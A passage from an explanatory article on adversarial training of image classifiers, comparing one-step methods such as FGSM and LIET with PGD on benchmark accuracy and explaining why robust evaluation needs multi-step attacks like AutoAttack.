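|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
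| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

LIET, a one-step method that removes label information from the training attack, comes within half a point of the best multi-step result and takes a little over a third as long. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. The row with weight averaging is the fairer comparison because the one-step methods also use averaging, and LIET roughly matches PGD there.

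On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was again almost equal, at 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for PGD with averaging, but LIET's clean accuracy was 7 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET was 0.1 points ahead under AutoAttack and 3 points behind on clean images. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's inventors, though they publish their code and settings.

The table makes training with plain FGSM look safer than it is. Pan and Yao evaluate the weights from the epoch that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a later collapse in robustness doesn't lower the score. Anyone who uses one-step training needs to test the model regularly with a multi-step attack and keep the weights that do best.

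### What a sound test needs

Many steps are essential, because even an iterative attack can miss a collapse if it takes only a few. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. In another of Pan's runs, the network's score under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test set.

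Testing with more steps of the same attack may not be enough either. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a one-step training method called SSAT scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. For PGD training with weight averaging, the gap was less than 4 points.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on differences between logits, which still works when the softmax is saturated;
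- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

A prediction counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Square Attack, the last of them, often adds little. On Pan's networks, FAB and Square Attack together changed the result by at most 0.02 points, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested. Square Attack is still worth running because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

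RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at ε = 8. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the leader in June 2026 was a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues. They had reported an accuracy of about 74% in 2024, so even the best model fails on about a quarter of the test images. Several strong older models scored between 63% and 66% in a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard used by *Auto-ART* (2026).

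Better training methods explain only part of the 24-point gap between the leader and the best ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Leading entries also use larger networks and, in some cases, hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Pan and Yao warn that these collections may include pictures very similar to the test images, which would inflate the scores.

### What an FGSM test can still show

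A model's resistance to FGSM shows only that one perturbation per image didn't fool it. A successful attack does show that the model has a weakness, and anyone can confirm each example with a single forward pass.

FGSM is useful as a quick first check. Testing 10,000 images with it takes 10,000 gradient computations, while the PGD test that Wong and colleagues used, with 50 steps from each of ten starting points, takes up to 5 million. If a model does badly under FGSM, we know it is vulnerable without running PGD.

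FGSM can also reveal faults when run alongside other tests. Higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean ones suggests label leaking. If an iterative attack does worse than FGSM, the cause is probably a bad step size or a masked gradient. A sudden rise in FGSM accuracy during training is a reason to run PGD at once, because it can be a sign of catastrophic overfitting.
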